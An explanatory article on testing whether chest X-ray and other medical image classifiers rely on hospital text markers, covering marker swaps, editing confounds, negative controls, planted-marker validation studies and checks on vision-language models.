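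A probability of one in a million is also hard to take literally. When two classes are easy to separate, training keeps pushing a network's probabilities closer to 0 or 1, and here the source separated the classes almost perfectly. An effect of 13.85 in this network may therefore be no more serious than an effect of 3 in a network that gives less extreme probabilities.

Swapping the markers between the two images reduced the difference in their scores from 23.86 to 4.38, or by about four fifths. For this pair, the network was clearly responding strongly to the markers or to something else in the same small patches.

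Even after the swap, the positive image had the higher score, so this pair's contribution to the AUROC would not have changed. Something else in the images, perhaps the lungs or another site cue, was enough to rank them correctly.

### What two pairs cannot show

In the second pair, swapping the markers changed the outputs by 0.09 and 0.01 log odds, and many random patches had a greater effect. The researchers had chosen this pair because its markers were not bright on the heatmaps, so the result supports their claim that the heatmaps can identify influential markers. It also matters for generalising from the first pair, because it shows that the marker effect can range from about 14 to almost nothing.

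The average effect could be anywhere in between. DeGrave and colleagues chose both pairs because of what the heatmaps showed, so a fair estimate for the dataset would require a random sample of images instead. The figures also show only single output values, not how much they would vary among the five networks trained on each dataset.

The swap also cannot show how much of the networks' performance came from markers. Measuring that would require aligned and conflicting test sets. Physics World reports that "model performance depended upon text markers" when the researchers swapped the text, but the preprint's swap measured the outputs for individual images, not performance. Janizek told the Allen School that, when auditing medical AI in general, "problems only become clear once you look at many images", and this applies equally well to marker swaps.

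Swapping markers showed that a small patch containing a marker could drastically change the estimate of at least one of these networks. For both images, the estimate changed in the direction the researchers had predicted. Together with the heatmaps and the CycleGAN results, this makes it likely that markers influenced many other predictions, but it does not show how many.

### Shortcuts that survive an outside test

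Like Zech and colleagues, the researchers warn that some shortcuts, such as the patient's sex and the view (AP or PA), also work at other hospitals. They trained networks to identify sex or view, and these had an AUROC of at least 0.949 on the dataset not used in training. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore detect sex or view at a new hospital, which would help it wherever they had the same link with COVID-19.

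The preprint reports that women made up 43.5 per cent of the NIH images and 35.8 per cent of the GitHub-COVID images. In the Spanish data, the corresponding shares were 50.9 and 43.2 per cent. The share of men was therefore 7.7 percentage points higher in the COVID-19 source both times, and ranking images by sex alone would give an AUROC of about 0.54 in either dataset. Sex is a shortcut that would still work in an external test here, but it can explain only a small part of an AUROC of 0.70 or 0.76.

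The link between X-ray view and image source reversed between the two datasets. In Dataset I, 26 per cent of the images from the COVID-19 source were AP (anteroposterior), compared with 40 per cent of the others. In Dataset II, the figures were 58.1 and 4.7 per cent, so ranking its images by view alone would give an AUC of about 0.77. A network that had learned the link from Dataset I would therefore do worse on Dataset II. Relying on view would help on an external test only if both hospitals tended to use the views in the same way.

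The position of the shoulders may be more important. DeGrave and colleagues found that it differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network could use it in either one. A network that did so might have scored well on an outside test. The shoulder edits exposed the cue because they changed it directly, which works whether or not the cue is a reliable sign of COVID-19 at the second hospital.

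The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. For the networks trained on Dataset II, this follows from the 60 per cent loss if shortcuts caused all of that loss. The networks trained on Dataset I kept slightly more than half of their performance, so the conclusion holds for them only if some of what remained also came from shortcuts, such as shoulder position. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure it in the preprint.

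### Later studies

Other researchers soon reached similar conclusions about COVID-19 classifiers. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used 655 chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19 and 1,069 pre-pandemic X-rays from patients with other kinds of pneumonia. It cites the heatmaps and generated images of DeGrave and colleagues to support its own observation that networks learned shortcuts. The two studies agree about shortcuts in general, but this does not make the estimate of the marker effect more precise.

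*Automatic COVID-19 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (*Medical Physics*, 2022) is harder to reconcile with a large role for markers. It confirms that networks trained on combined datasets tend to learn where an X-ray came from, but attributes this to differences in overall pixel values "rather than embedded text or symbols". Setting every pixel outside the lungs to zero, which would remove nearly all markers, did not change how well the networks classified the images.

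Both results could be right. The studies used different networks, and a network may respond strongly to a marker even though it could identify the source from other cues. Removing the markers would then reduce performance only slightly. The positive image in the first swap fits this explanation, because it kept a probability of 0.99 after losing its marker.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) swaps whole images to test programs that answer written questions about an X-ray. The researchers keep the question the same but replace the X-ray with one from another patient. In one version, the new patient has the opposite label for the finding in question, so the answer should change. In the other, the label is the same, so the answer should not change. The main measure is the difference between the two rates of change. In an invented example, if 60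 per cent of answers change in the first version and 45 per cent in the second, the difference is only 15 points, and most of the changes have little to do with the finding.

A whole-image swap replaces the lungs along with the markers, so it cannot isolate the markers' effect. A similar comparison would be useful in a test of markers alone. A tester could make two edited copies of a COVID-19 image, replacing its marker with one from the negative source in the first and with a different marker from its own source in the second. Both edits would put a real marker in the same place, but if the network used marker style to identify the source, its output should change more after the first edit.

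## When does a shifted prediction not mean reliance on the marker?

A marker test assumes that only the marker changes, but pasting in a letter also adds edges, covers whatever was underneath and can alter the brightness of the whole image. Any of these may shift the prediction. The prediction may also shift because the marker is an unfamiliar bright object, even if the classifier has not learned to link it with a disease.

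### Reactions to marks absent from the training data

The clearest evidence that a marker can shift a prediction without the network having learned to rely on it comes from skin photographs and breast ultrasound scans. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) sorted two public collections by hand into images with and without a distracting mark, a ruler in the skin photographs and an annotation in the ultrasound scans. They trained networks only on unmarked images, so the networks could not learn to associate the mark with a diagnosis. They then made a clean copy of each of the 478 marked images by replacing the mark with pixels from elsewhere in the same image. The mark changed some of the networks' diagnoses, sometimes from right to wrong and sometimes from wrong to right.

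An unfamiliar object might be expected to make a network less confident. But when the researchers tried to pick out the ruler images by the network's confidence, one type of network gave an AUROC of 0.493, about what guessing would give. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest two reasons. The mark may resemble a pattern that did predict a label in the training data, and networks of this kind tend to give high confidence to images far from any they were trained on. A large and confident shift is therefore not proof of a learned shortcut. (The clean copies are edited images too, so some of the changes may come from the repair and not from the mark.)

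Classifiers can also mistake a foreign object for disease. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) describes a classifier that confused a port, a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs, with a mass. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a program for drafting radiology reports that identified an apple in a synthetic image as a breast prosthesis, with high confidence. This is a single example from the developer, but a round metal token could similarly raise the probability of a mass. If so, a plain bright disc of the same size should have a similar effect.

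This kind of reaction is still a fault. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks on skin photographs without ink marks. Accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on photographs with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black ink. These were different photographs, so some of that loss may come from harder cases. The distinction between this reaction and reliance on the marker matters mainly for choosing a correction, because breaking the link between hospital tokens and disease in the training data will not help much if the network reacts to any bright object it has not seen before.

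### What else changes when a tester pastes in a marker

The straight border of a rectangular cut-out can affect the prediction because the early layers of a convolutional network respond strongly to edges. Anthony and Kamnitsas smoothed the boundaries of their repairs and avoided image generators, which might have added new artefacts. To measure the effect of the border alone, a tester can slightly brighten a rectangle of the recipient's background and change nothing else.

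A tester can separate the effect of the letter from that of the donor background around it by pasting in a piece of that background without the letter. If this shifts the prediction as much as pasting in the letter did, the test has not shown that the classifier relies on the marker.

If the marker covers anatomy, a changed prediction may be reasonable, because the classifier has less evidence about the patient. Repeating the test on images where the marker covers only empty background avoids this problem.

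Position can matter even when the marker covers nothing important. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) copied objects from one photograph into another and ran object detectors, which locate and name things in a picture. The added object sometimes changed how a detector named other things in the scene, and moving it slightly could change the result again. The detectors were for everyday photographs, so we can't use the experiment to estimate the effect in X-ray classifiers, but it is a good reason to test several nearby marker positions. If the prediction changes a lot when the marker moves by a few pixels, the result at any one position is weak evidence about whether the classifier relies on the marker.

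A prediction can shift because saving the edited image compressed it again. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail across the whole image, so a tester who opens a JPEG, pastes in a letter and saves it again also recompresses the lungs. Comparing the new file with the original then measures the combined effect of the letter and the extra compression. To avoid this, the tester can open and re-save the original with the same settings, or edit the uncompressed hospital file and export both versions in the same way.

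### How one bright letter can darken the whole image

Software usually rescales a radiograph's pixel values before the image reaches the network, for example by dividing every pixel by the brightest value in the image. If the brightest pixel is 200, a lung pixel of 100 becomes 100/200 = 0.50. If the tester then pastes in a letter with a value of 255, the same lung pixel becomes 100/255 = 0.39.

Suppose preprocessing divides each image by its maximum pixel value, and an inserted letter raises that maximum from 200 to 255. The letter might cover only half a per cent of the image, but the rest of the image is multiplied by 200/255, or 0.78, which also reduces contrast. A patch of pneumonia with an original pixel value of 140 might go from being 0.20 brighter than the surrounding lung to only 0.16 brighter. A classifier could lower its estimate of pneumonia for that reason alone, and so appear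 to rely on letters when it had learned nothing about them.

Scaling images by their brightest pixel is common. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) gives the code that produced the images in CheXpert, a widely used collection of more than 220,000 chest radiographs. The code divides each image by its maximum pixel value. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), Johnson, Pollard and colleagues subtracted the lowest pixel value and then divided by the highest remaining one. *Collaborative Training of Medical Artificial Intelligence Models with non-uniform Labels* (2022) adopted their method for five collections.

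All three then applied histogram equalisation, which spreads out the pixel values so that each shade of grey is about equally common. This removes most of the problem, because a pixel's equalised value depends on its rank among the other pixels, and dividing them all by the same number doesn't change their ranks. A letter covering half a per cent of the image can shift the ranks by only about half a per cent, or one or two shades out of 255, apart from rounding. The problem remains in software that only divides by the maximum.

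Changes in image scaling can greatly affect a classifier's performance. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) tested a classifier of breast density on mammograms from one type of scanner. The AUROC was 0.52 when each image was scaled over its full range of values. Using the brightness range chosen for display raised it to 0.80, and a further correction for exposure raised it to 0.89. A pasted letter would probably change an image less than these adjustments did, but a tester cannot assume that the effect is negligible.

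The tester can prevent this by scaling both versions with the same constant. Dividing both by the maximum of the original image, 200 in the example, keeps the lung pixel at 0.50. The letter would become 1.28, so the software has to cap it at 1. A developer can avoid the problem by using the same constants for every image, as Anthony and colleagues did. Another option is to ignore the most extreme values. *Intensity Normalization Techniques and Their Effect on the Robustness and Predictive Power* (2024), a study of breast MRI, describes scaling by minimum and maximum as highly sensitive to outliers and compares it with scaling from the 1st to the 99th percentile. However, changing the method for a finished classifier would mean testing a different system from the one the hospital uses.

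Fixed constants also have a drawback, because real markers affect processing too. If one hospital uses very bright lead letters, the software will darken all of its images, and a network could learn to recognise the hospital by its darker lungs. A test with fixed constants would miss this, so it is worth running the test both ways. Suppose the marker effect is 0.9 log odds when the software recalculates the maximum and 0.2 when the tester holds it fixed (again, invented numbers). The hospital should expect a change of 0.9 if its staff start using such letters, but only 0.2 of that would come from the letter itself and the rest from the change in brightness.

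### Choosing negative controls

No single control covers all of these possibilities, so a tester needs several, each closer to the real edit than the last.

| Control | What it has in common with the real edit | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch from the other image | Size and method of pasting | The effect of replacing any patch |
| Blank box in the marker's place | Position and area covered | The effect of hiding what was there |
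| High-contrast nonsense glyph | Position, brightness and sharp edges | The effect of any bright, unfamiliar shape |
| Another marker from the image's own source | All of these, plus the form of a real marker | The effect of exchanging one real marker for another |
| The tested marker, moved | The marker itself | The effect of its position |

Random patches, the control that DeGrave and colleagues used, are weak on their own because almost any bright, sharp object might stand out against soft tissue, ribs or dark background. They can also be too strict, because some land on the lungs and change the prediction for good medical reasons, which can make a real marker effect look ordinary by comparison.

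An experiment by Anthony and colleagues suggests that a control patch should be as bright as the marker. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright on an X-ray, and then added squares covering 1 per cent of the image. A method that looks for unusual patterns inside the network detected bright squares better than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the method detected dark squares better. The experiment measured detection of the squares, not changes in diagnosis.

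Covering a marker with a blank box can itself change a prediction, because networks can react strongly to blanks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), in which a convolutional network received a picture of a flatworm with pieces missing. It gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", whether or not the missing pieces were important. Vision transformers process an image as a set of separate pieces, so they can leave out the pieces containing the marker without needing a box. In MIMIC-CXR-JPG, Johnson and colleagues painted black boxes over dates and patient identifiers to protect privacy, so a network trained on these images together with another collection could learn to use black boxes as a cue to an image's site.

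The nonsense glyph should have the same size, brightness and stroke width as the letter but not resemble any real marker. Several glyphs are better than one, because different objects can have very different effects. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) inserted black frames, ruler marks and red circles into 884 images of skin lesions. One type of object changed the classification of 197 images from benign to malignant, while another did so for only about 1.5 per cent of images. If editing itself had been the main cause, the two figures would probably have been closer.

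For a claim about hospital tokens, the most informative control is another marker from the image's own source. For each image, the tester subtracts the effect of the control from the effect of the tested marker:

excess effect = d(tested marker) − d(control)

In an invented example, replacing a letter with one from another hospital raises the log odds by 1.0 on average, replacing it with another letter from the same hospital raises them by 0.8, and random patches raise them by 0.1. Only 0.2 of the increase can be due to a difference between the hospitals' markers, because a different letter from the same hospital accounts for the other 0.8. Comparing the swap only with random patches would give an excess effect of 0.9 and make the classifier seem to rely strongly on the hospital's style.

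Moving the marker can help rule out editing artefacts, although it is not a strict negative control because the marker still carries information about its source. A paste edge should have a similar effect in any empty corner, so an effect that appears only in the donor hospital's usual corner suggests a learned response. An effect that appears in every corner could be either learned or an artefact, since a network can learn to recognise a letter anywhere in the image.

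With enough images, even a trivial difference will pass a statistical test. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) pasted a ruler onto 196 skin images and measured the average absolute change in the output of two classifiers. Both changes were tiny, 0.001 for one classifier and 0.006 for the other, yet the difference between them had a p-value below 0.0001.

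### Markers that carry information about the patient

Even in a well-controlled test, a shifted prediction may not be a mistake, because some markers carry information about the patient. Johnson and colleagues deliberately kept text about the patient's position when they removed identifiers, and some of their images name a ward, such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit). A doctor who reads "MICU", "PORTABLE" or "SUPINE" learns something about how ill the patient is likely to be.

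*Addressing Chest Radiograph Projection Bias in Deep Classification Models* (Pereira, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 12 per cent of the NIH images labelled with edema (fluid in the lungs) are PA, the standing view, compared with 65 per cent of those with no finding. Among images with one of these two labels, the odds of edema are therefore about 14 times as high for an AP image as for a PA image (a difference of 2.6 log odds). A classifier that raised its estimate of edema for AP images could therefore be seen as making sensible use of the evidence. Pereira and colleagues accept that such a classifier might be right most of the time, and that one trained mostly on AP images could work well in intensive care.

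They object that the classifier would not be recognising the disease, and would probably fail wherever the disease was not linked to the view. In an intensive care unit where every image is AP, for example, the letters "AP" cannot help to tell one patient from another. The patients harmed may be those who do not look ill. The researchers' ordinary network detected 90 per cent of edema cases in AP images but only 52 per cent in PA images. When they trained a network to ignore the view, the figures were closer, at 82 and 69 per cent, but it was slightly worse at ranking this collection's images, with the AUROC for edema falling from 0.905 to 0.876.

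Whether the response is a fault therefore depends on the classifier's purpose. Using the word "PORTABLE" is defensible in a classifier meant to estimate a patient's risk from everything known, as long as the word is still linked to risk at that hospital. If the classifier is meant to report what the lungs show, the response is a fault, because the doctor already knows that the patient is in bed and may count that fact twice. A developer who wants to use the patient's location can supply it as a separate input, which a hospital can check and adjust.

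A strong response to the printed word is harder to justify than a response to the view itself. Pereira and colleagues predicted the view from their network's disease features with an AUROC of 0.993, so the anatomy already shows which view was taken. If a tester pastes "AP" onto a clearly PA image and the estimate rises sharply, the classifier is relying on the label over the anatomy.

In a few people the heart and other organs are mirrored, and the L or R marking the side helps a doctor tell this condition from an accidentally flipped image. A program that reports the condition should therefore respond when an L becomes an R. Training can make the letter even more important. Luo and colleagues randomly flipped some training images from left to right to add variety, so their networks saw ordinary hearts on both sides. After such training, the heart's position alone no longer indicates whether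 the organs are mirrored, and only the letter does. But mirrored organs are not among the 14 findings in the NIH labels, so a classifier for those findings has little legitimate use for the letter. Neither program's predictions should change when one hospital's L is replaced with another's.

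## Does the test find reliance that was planted on purpose?

Nobody knows in advance whether a hospital's finished classifier relies on markers, so the result of a marker test on it can't be checked against a known answer. To create a case with a known answer, researchers can plant a marker by adding a tag or symbol to the training images of one class. They then train a network and see whether the test detects the marker's influence. For comparison, they train another network on the same images without the marker. A good test should find a large effect in the first network and almost none in the second.

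A network may not learn to use a planted marker, so a test that finds no effect hasn't necessarily failed. Planting the marker at several rates can help, because an effect that grows with the rate is probably learned. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports this pattern in skin images, where the network relied more on a microscope artefact as a sign of melanoma when the artefact was planted at a higher rate.

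### A hospital tag on hand X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues planted three signals in hand and knee radiographs: the "MGH" tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The task was to sort 12,282 hand images into five stages of growth, or 5,778 knee images into five grades of arthritis. They assigned each signal to a single class, so that in the hand images, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty stage. They trained five networks for each condition, from different random starting points.

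The check for whether a network relied on a signal was to insert that signal into test images and calculate the network's spurious score. Networks scoring above 0.85 counted as "spurious" and those below 0.1 as "normal".

Insertion was therefore the reference standard in this experiment, so the results cannot show how often insertion itself fails. A network that had partly learned the tag and scored 0.5 would belong to neither group. A network could also count as "normal" while relying heavily on a shortcut that nobody tested, such as one clinic's lettering that happened to be more common on the X-rays of older children.

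The researchers were testing explanation methods, including four kinds of heatmap. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted signal, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. The results for the hand radiographs were:

| Heatmap method | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, network ignores it | Blur, network relies on it |
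|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag moderately well when the network relied on it and almost as well when the network ignored it, so a bright tag on a heatmap is weak evidence of reliance. For the blur, they hardly resembled the ideal heatmap. Yet adding the blur to an image changed these same networks' predictions, since a network counted as spurious only if it scored above 0.85. Editing can reveal reliance on a signal that heatmaps barely show, but only if the tester thinks to make that edit.

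Another method, TCAV, measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that the user defines with example images. When the researchers tested for the planted signals specifically, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, it did not distinguish the spurious networks from the normal ones.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The network identified dog breeds, so the results may not apply to radiologists looking at X-rays. Participants who saw only a spurious network's predictions gave it a median of 4, even when the researchers had warned them about possible spurious signals. Those who saw an explanation but had no warning gave it a median of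 3, whichever explanation method was used. Only those who had both the warning and a TCAV explanation clearly rejected it, with a median of 2.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations may contain more information than people can see in them. They planted a square, a stripe or random noise in images of simple drawn shapes. For each artefact they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, then trained a separate classifier to tell the two groups apart from their explanations. Given heatmaps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80 per cent of the time for the square and 72 per cent for the noise, where guessing would give 50 per cent. But it had learned from 140 networks whose reliance on that artefact was already known, and a hospital with one classifier and no particular marker in mind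 has no comparable set of networks.

### Three planted markers in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted markers in chest radiographs from CheXpert and trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart. The markers were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted shape that hid part of the lower image. Each marker appeared on 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the training images with an enlarged heart and on none of the images without one.

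The test images had the marker at the same rate as the training images. For all three markers, the AUROC rose with the rate, reaching almost 1 at 100 per cent. The study reports no AUROC on clean images for the contaminated networks, so we can't tell how well they could still recognise an enlarged heart without the marker.

Sun and colleagues scored each heatmap by the share of the marker's pixels that fell within the 10 per cent of pixels the heatmap ranked as most important. SHAP, which rates whole patches of the image, scored extremely well on the tag but poorly on the vertical lines. Attri-Net, a classifier that produces a map for each disease and predicts from it, had the best balance of scores across the three markers. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training data had contained the marker. This agrees with the hand radiographs, where it highlighted the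 tag most strongly in both groups of networks.

Like Adebayo and colleagues, Sun and colleagues used a form of insertion test to decide what counted as reliance. They scored a heatmap only if the predicted class was different with and without the marker. For some networks trained at the 100 per cent rate, they had no results because no image met this condition, even though the AUROC was almost 1.

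The paper does not explain why, but one possibility is that the marker changed the scores without moving them across the threshold. Suppose a network gives every image without the marker a probability of 0.60 and every image with it 0.99 (invented numbers). If the marker appears on every diseased image and no others, the AUROC is 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the network calls every image positive, so the flip rate is 0. The marker effect is 4.2 log odds, so measuring it would have revealed the reliance.

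The condition also causes a problem for networks that never saw a marker in training. The study reports heatmap scores for these networks, so a marker must have changed the predicted class of some images, presumably because it was an unfamiliar object. The study treats highlighting the marker as an error for these networks, but if the marker changed the prediction, a heatmap that highlighted it may have been correct.

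### Symbols that were sometimes wrong

The "MGH" tag and the markers in the enlarged-heart study never appeared on images of the wrong class. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* used less reliable markers. The researchers chose a symbol for each of five chest conditions and added symbols to training images from MIMIC-CXR. They gave 81 per cent of the images symbols for conditions the patient had, gave 9 per cent symbols for conditions the patient did not have, and added no symbols to the other 10 per cent.

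An image with edema therefore had an 81 per cent chance of carrying the edema symbol, and an image without edema had a 9 per cent chance. Ranking the training images by this symbol alone would give an AUROC of (0.81 + 0.91)/2, or 0.86. A network trained on unmarked images achieved about the same AUROC, 0.866.

The symbols were probably even more useful than this, because their number also helps show whether the marking is correct. A patient with one of the five conditions gets one symbol if the marking is correct and four if it is wrong. A patient with none gets either no symbols or five. A network that treated one or two symbols as correct and three or more as wrong would rarely be wrong, except on patients with at least three of the conditions.

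The researchers tested the networks on two versions of 234 CheXpert images, an aligned version called "Shortcut" and a conflicting version called "Adversarial".

The study compared an ordinary convolutional network with CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network together so that each X-ray matches its own report. The researchers hoped that CLIP would ignore the symbols, since the reports do not mention them. They then trained each network further on symbol-free images, using 1 per cent of the CheXpert training set.

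| Network | Training images | Clean | Aligned | Conflicting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unmarked | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.001 |
| Ordinary | With symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| CLIP | Unmarked | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 | 0.028 |
| CLIP | With symbols | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 | 0.781 |
| CLIP, trained further | Unmarked | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.819 | −0.012 |
| CLIP, trained further | With symbols | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 | 0.249 |

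This is good evidence that inserting a marker can detect planted reliance. Every network trained with symbols had a much larger gap than any network trained without them. The small gaps in the networks trained on unmarked images show that the symbols did not disturb a network that had never learned them. The test even detected the partial reliance in the last row.

The claim in the study's title needs some qualification. Before the further training, CLIP still relied heavily on the symbols, with a gap of 0.781. This is not very surprising, because the reports describe the conditions the symbols stand for, so a symbol can help match an image with its report. The large difference between the methods appeared only after the further training, when the gap was 0.249 for CLIP and 0.980 for the ordinary network.

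### Marks inserted into vision-language models

CLIP is a vision-language model, a program that learns from images and text together. Others, such as GPT-5.5, can answer written questions about an image. Outside testers cannot plant a marker in a commercial model's training data, so they have no known shortcut to look for. They can only insert a marker into an image and see how the model's answers change.

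At least some of these models can read inserted marks. In *Your other Left!* (2025), GPT-4o was more than 85 per cent accurate on questions about the relative positions of letters added to medical images.

In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) drew arrows on chest X-rays, imitating those that radiologists add in their viewing software. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose one of 12 labels for each X-ray. For each model, they considered only the X-rays it had labelled correctly without an arrow. An arrow pointing away from the true finding, chosen to suggest a particular wrong label, made 61.7 per cent of these answers wrong on average.

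Most of the changes that arrows caused in the models' answers look more like a general disturbance than reliance on what the arrow indicated. Only 16.5 per cent of the wrong answers were the label the arrow suggested, compared with about 9 per cent if they were spread evenly over the 11 wrong labels. An arrow pointing at the true finding also changed 42.4 per cent of the correct answers to wrong ones. By contrast, when a false clinical note, report or reason for the scan led to a wrong answer, that answer was the suggested label 74.6 per cent of the time.

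The models were also poor at the task without any arrows. They were right on 8.3 to 35.8 per cent of the X-rays, and guessing would give 8.3. Some of the correct answers must have been luck, and a lucky answer may change after almost any edit. For the weakest model, only 20 X-rays qualified for the comparison, and fewer still were available with arrows. Lee and colleagues add that the arrows may have been less specific than the text, since an arrow can point to a place without showing which disease it suggests. Arrows pointing at empty background would have been a useful negative control.

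An unchanged answer can be misleading too. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* found that the medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" whatever the image. A tester who pasted hospital tokens onto its X-rays would find a flip rate of zero, but only because the model ignores the lungs as well as the tokens. Testers can catch this by first checking that a vision-language model's answers change when the whole X-ray does.

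### Do natural shortcuts behave like planted ones?

Some recent studies of CLIP models look at shortcuts that were already in the data. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models on pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). All six did worse on images without a chest drain, which suggests they used the drain as a shortcut. But the images with and without drains come from different patients, and a collapsed lung that needs no drain may be smaller and harder to see. Adding or removing a drain in the same image would separate these explanations.

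Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, studied one such model, MedCLIP, and report evidence that natural shortcuts behave much like planted ones. They built on an experiment by Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, who planted shortcuts in medical images and attached probes to the layers of the networks they trained. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the disease from one layer's output. Shortcuts spread over the whole image, such as noise, affected the confidence of probes at earlier layers than shortcuts confined to one place, such as a coloured square.

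Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes to MedCLIP's image network and looked for the same patterns. For pneumothorax in the NIH images, the probes' confidence rose in the late layers, as it had for planted squares, and they suggest that chest drains were the reason. But confidence rose late for pneumothorax images both with and without drains, so the rise may reflect the disease. The drain labels were also unreliable, because three of the five images they inspected were labeled "no drain" but showed one.

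Their PadChest images included a natural marker. X-rays from one of the two scanner makes had an "R" in the corner, and pneumothorax was much rarer on that scanner, which produced 29 of the 248 pneumothorax cases in the training images. The probes' confidence rose early, as it had for planted noise. The researchers could not tell whether the "R" or the scanner's noise was the cause, and the test set had only four pneumothorax cases from that scanner.

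A marker test could help separate these explanations. Replacing the "R" with the other scanner's marker would change the letter but not the noise. If the output hardly changed, the "R" would probably not be the main cause. Probes alone cannot settle this, because they detect information in a network whether or not its predictions depend on it. In *ICON decomposition*, probes flagged artefacts that the network had never seen in training.

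### How much weaker are natural markers?

The researchers who planted the five symbols say that their links between symbol and disease were probably stronger than those in typical data. It is possible to check this roughly. Let a be the share of images with the disease that carry a cue, and b the share of images without the disease that carry it. If the cue is unrelated to everything else in the image once the label is known, a classifier that gave it exactly the right weight would have a marker effect of

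expected effect = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(b/(1 − b))

The table applies this to cues from several studies. The hospital in the fourth row comes from the joint test set of Zech and colleagues, and the last row is invented.

| Cue | a | b | Expected effect (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag at the 20 per cent rate, Sun and colleagues | 0.20 | 0 | No upper limit |
| Tag at the 100 per cent rate, Sun and colleagues | 1.00 | 0 | No upper limit |
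| One planted symbol | 0.81 | 0.09 | 3.8 |
| Image from Mount Sinai instead of NIH | 0.92 | 0.20 | 3.8 |
| Scanner with the "R", Pedersen and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.50 | −2.0 |
| Weakly linked marker (invented) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.8 |

Lowering the tag's rate to 20 per cent made it less useful over the whole dataset but no less reliable where it appeared. It never appeared on an image without the disease, so a network could still treat it as proof of disease. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how the test would perform on a hospital token that both healthy and ill patients carry.

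Natural links can be as strong as planted ones. Coming from Mount Sinai predicted pneumonia about as well as a planted symbol predicted its condition, and in the COVID-19 datasets of DeGrave and colleagues, the source almost perfectly predicted the label. However, these figures reflect everything that distinguishes the hospital or scanner, not just its marker. The planted symbols were the only new feature in otherwise similar images, whereas a network can recognise a real hospital by combining the token with the contrast, the borders and the machine's noise. Changing the token may therefore produce only a small part of the expected effect.

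The planted markers were also easier to test because the researchers inserted the same tag or symbol they had used in training, at a size the network could detect. A copy of a real token may be a poor match for what the network learned, in which case the test will underestimate the network's reliance on that token.

The expected effect of a weakly linked marker might not exceed the effect of editing alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nonsense glyph of the same size shifts the log odds by 0.5 on average, and that the real marker's effect varies by about 0.6 from one training run to the next. An expected effect of 0.8 would then be hard to detect with one or two networks, while an effect of 3.8 would be obvious.

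A better experiment for this purpose would plant real hospital tokens at their normal size, on images with and without the disease, and gradually weaken the link between token and disease. The researchers might put a token on 80 per cent of diseased images and 20 per cent of the others, then on 70 and 30, then on 60 and 40. They could train several networks at each step, and several more with the token on half of each group, to find the weakest link the test reliably detects.

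## Can the test confirm that a fix worked?

A developer who finds that a classifier relies on a marker will probably try to fix it and then repeat the marker test. If the predictions still move as much as before, the fix has failed. If they barely move, the network may have stopped using the marker. But the second test may also have included too few images or inserted the same copy of the marker that was used in the fix, or the marker may never have reached the network.

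### Four ways to correct a classifier

- Masking covers or erases the markers before the network receives the image, during training, in use, or both.
- Randomising gives each training image a marker chosen without regard to its label, so that the marker no longer predicts the disease. (*RoentMod*, described in *RoentMod* (2025), is a related tool that edits X-rays to find and correct shortcuts.)
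- An attention penalty makes the network's training score worse whenever its output depends on the marker.
- Model editing finds the pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to the marker and suppresses it, often without further training.

### Comparing the original and corrected networks

The tester runs the original and corrected networks on the same images, with the same markers in the same places, and calculates the marker effect for each network. Testing the original network again shows whether these images and markers can reveal the reliance at all. If the mean effect is 0.05 log odds in the original network and 0.04 in the corrected one, the tester can learn almost nothing about the fix from the comparison.

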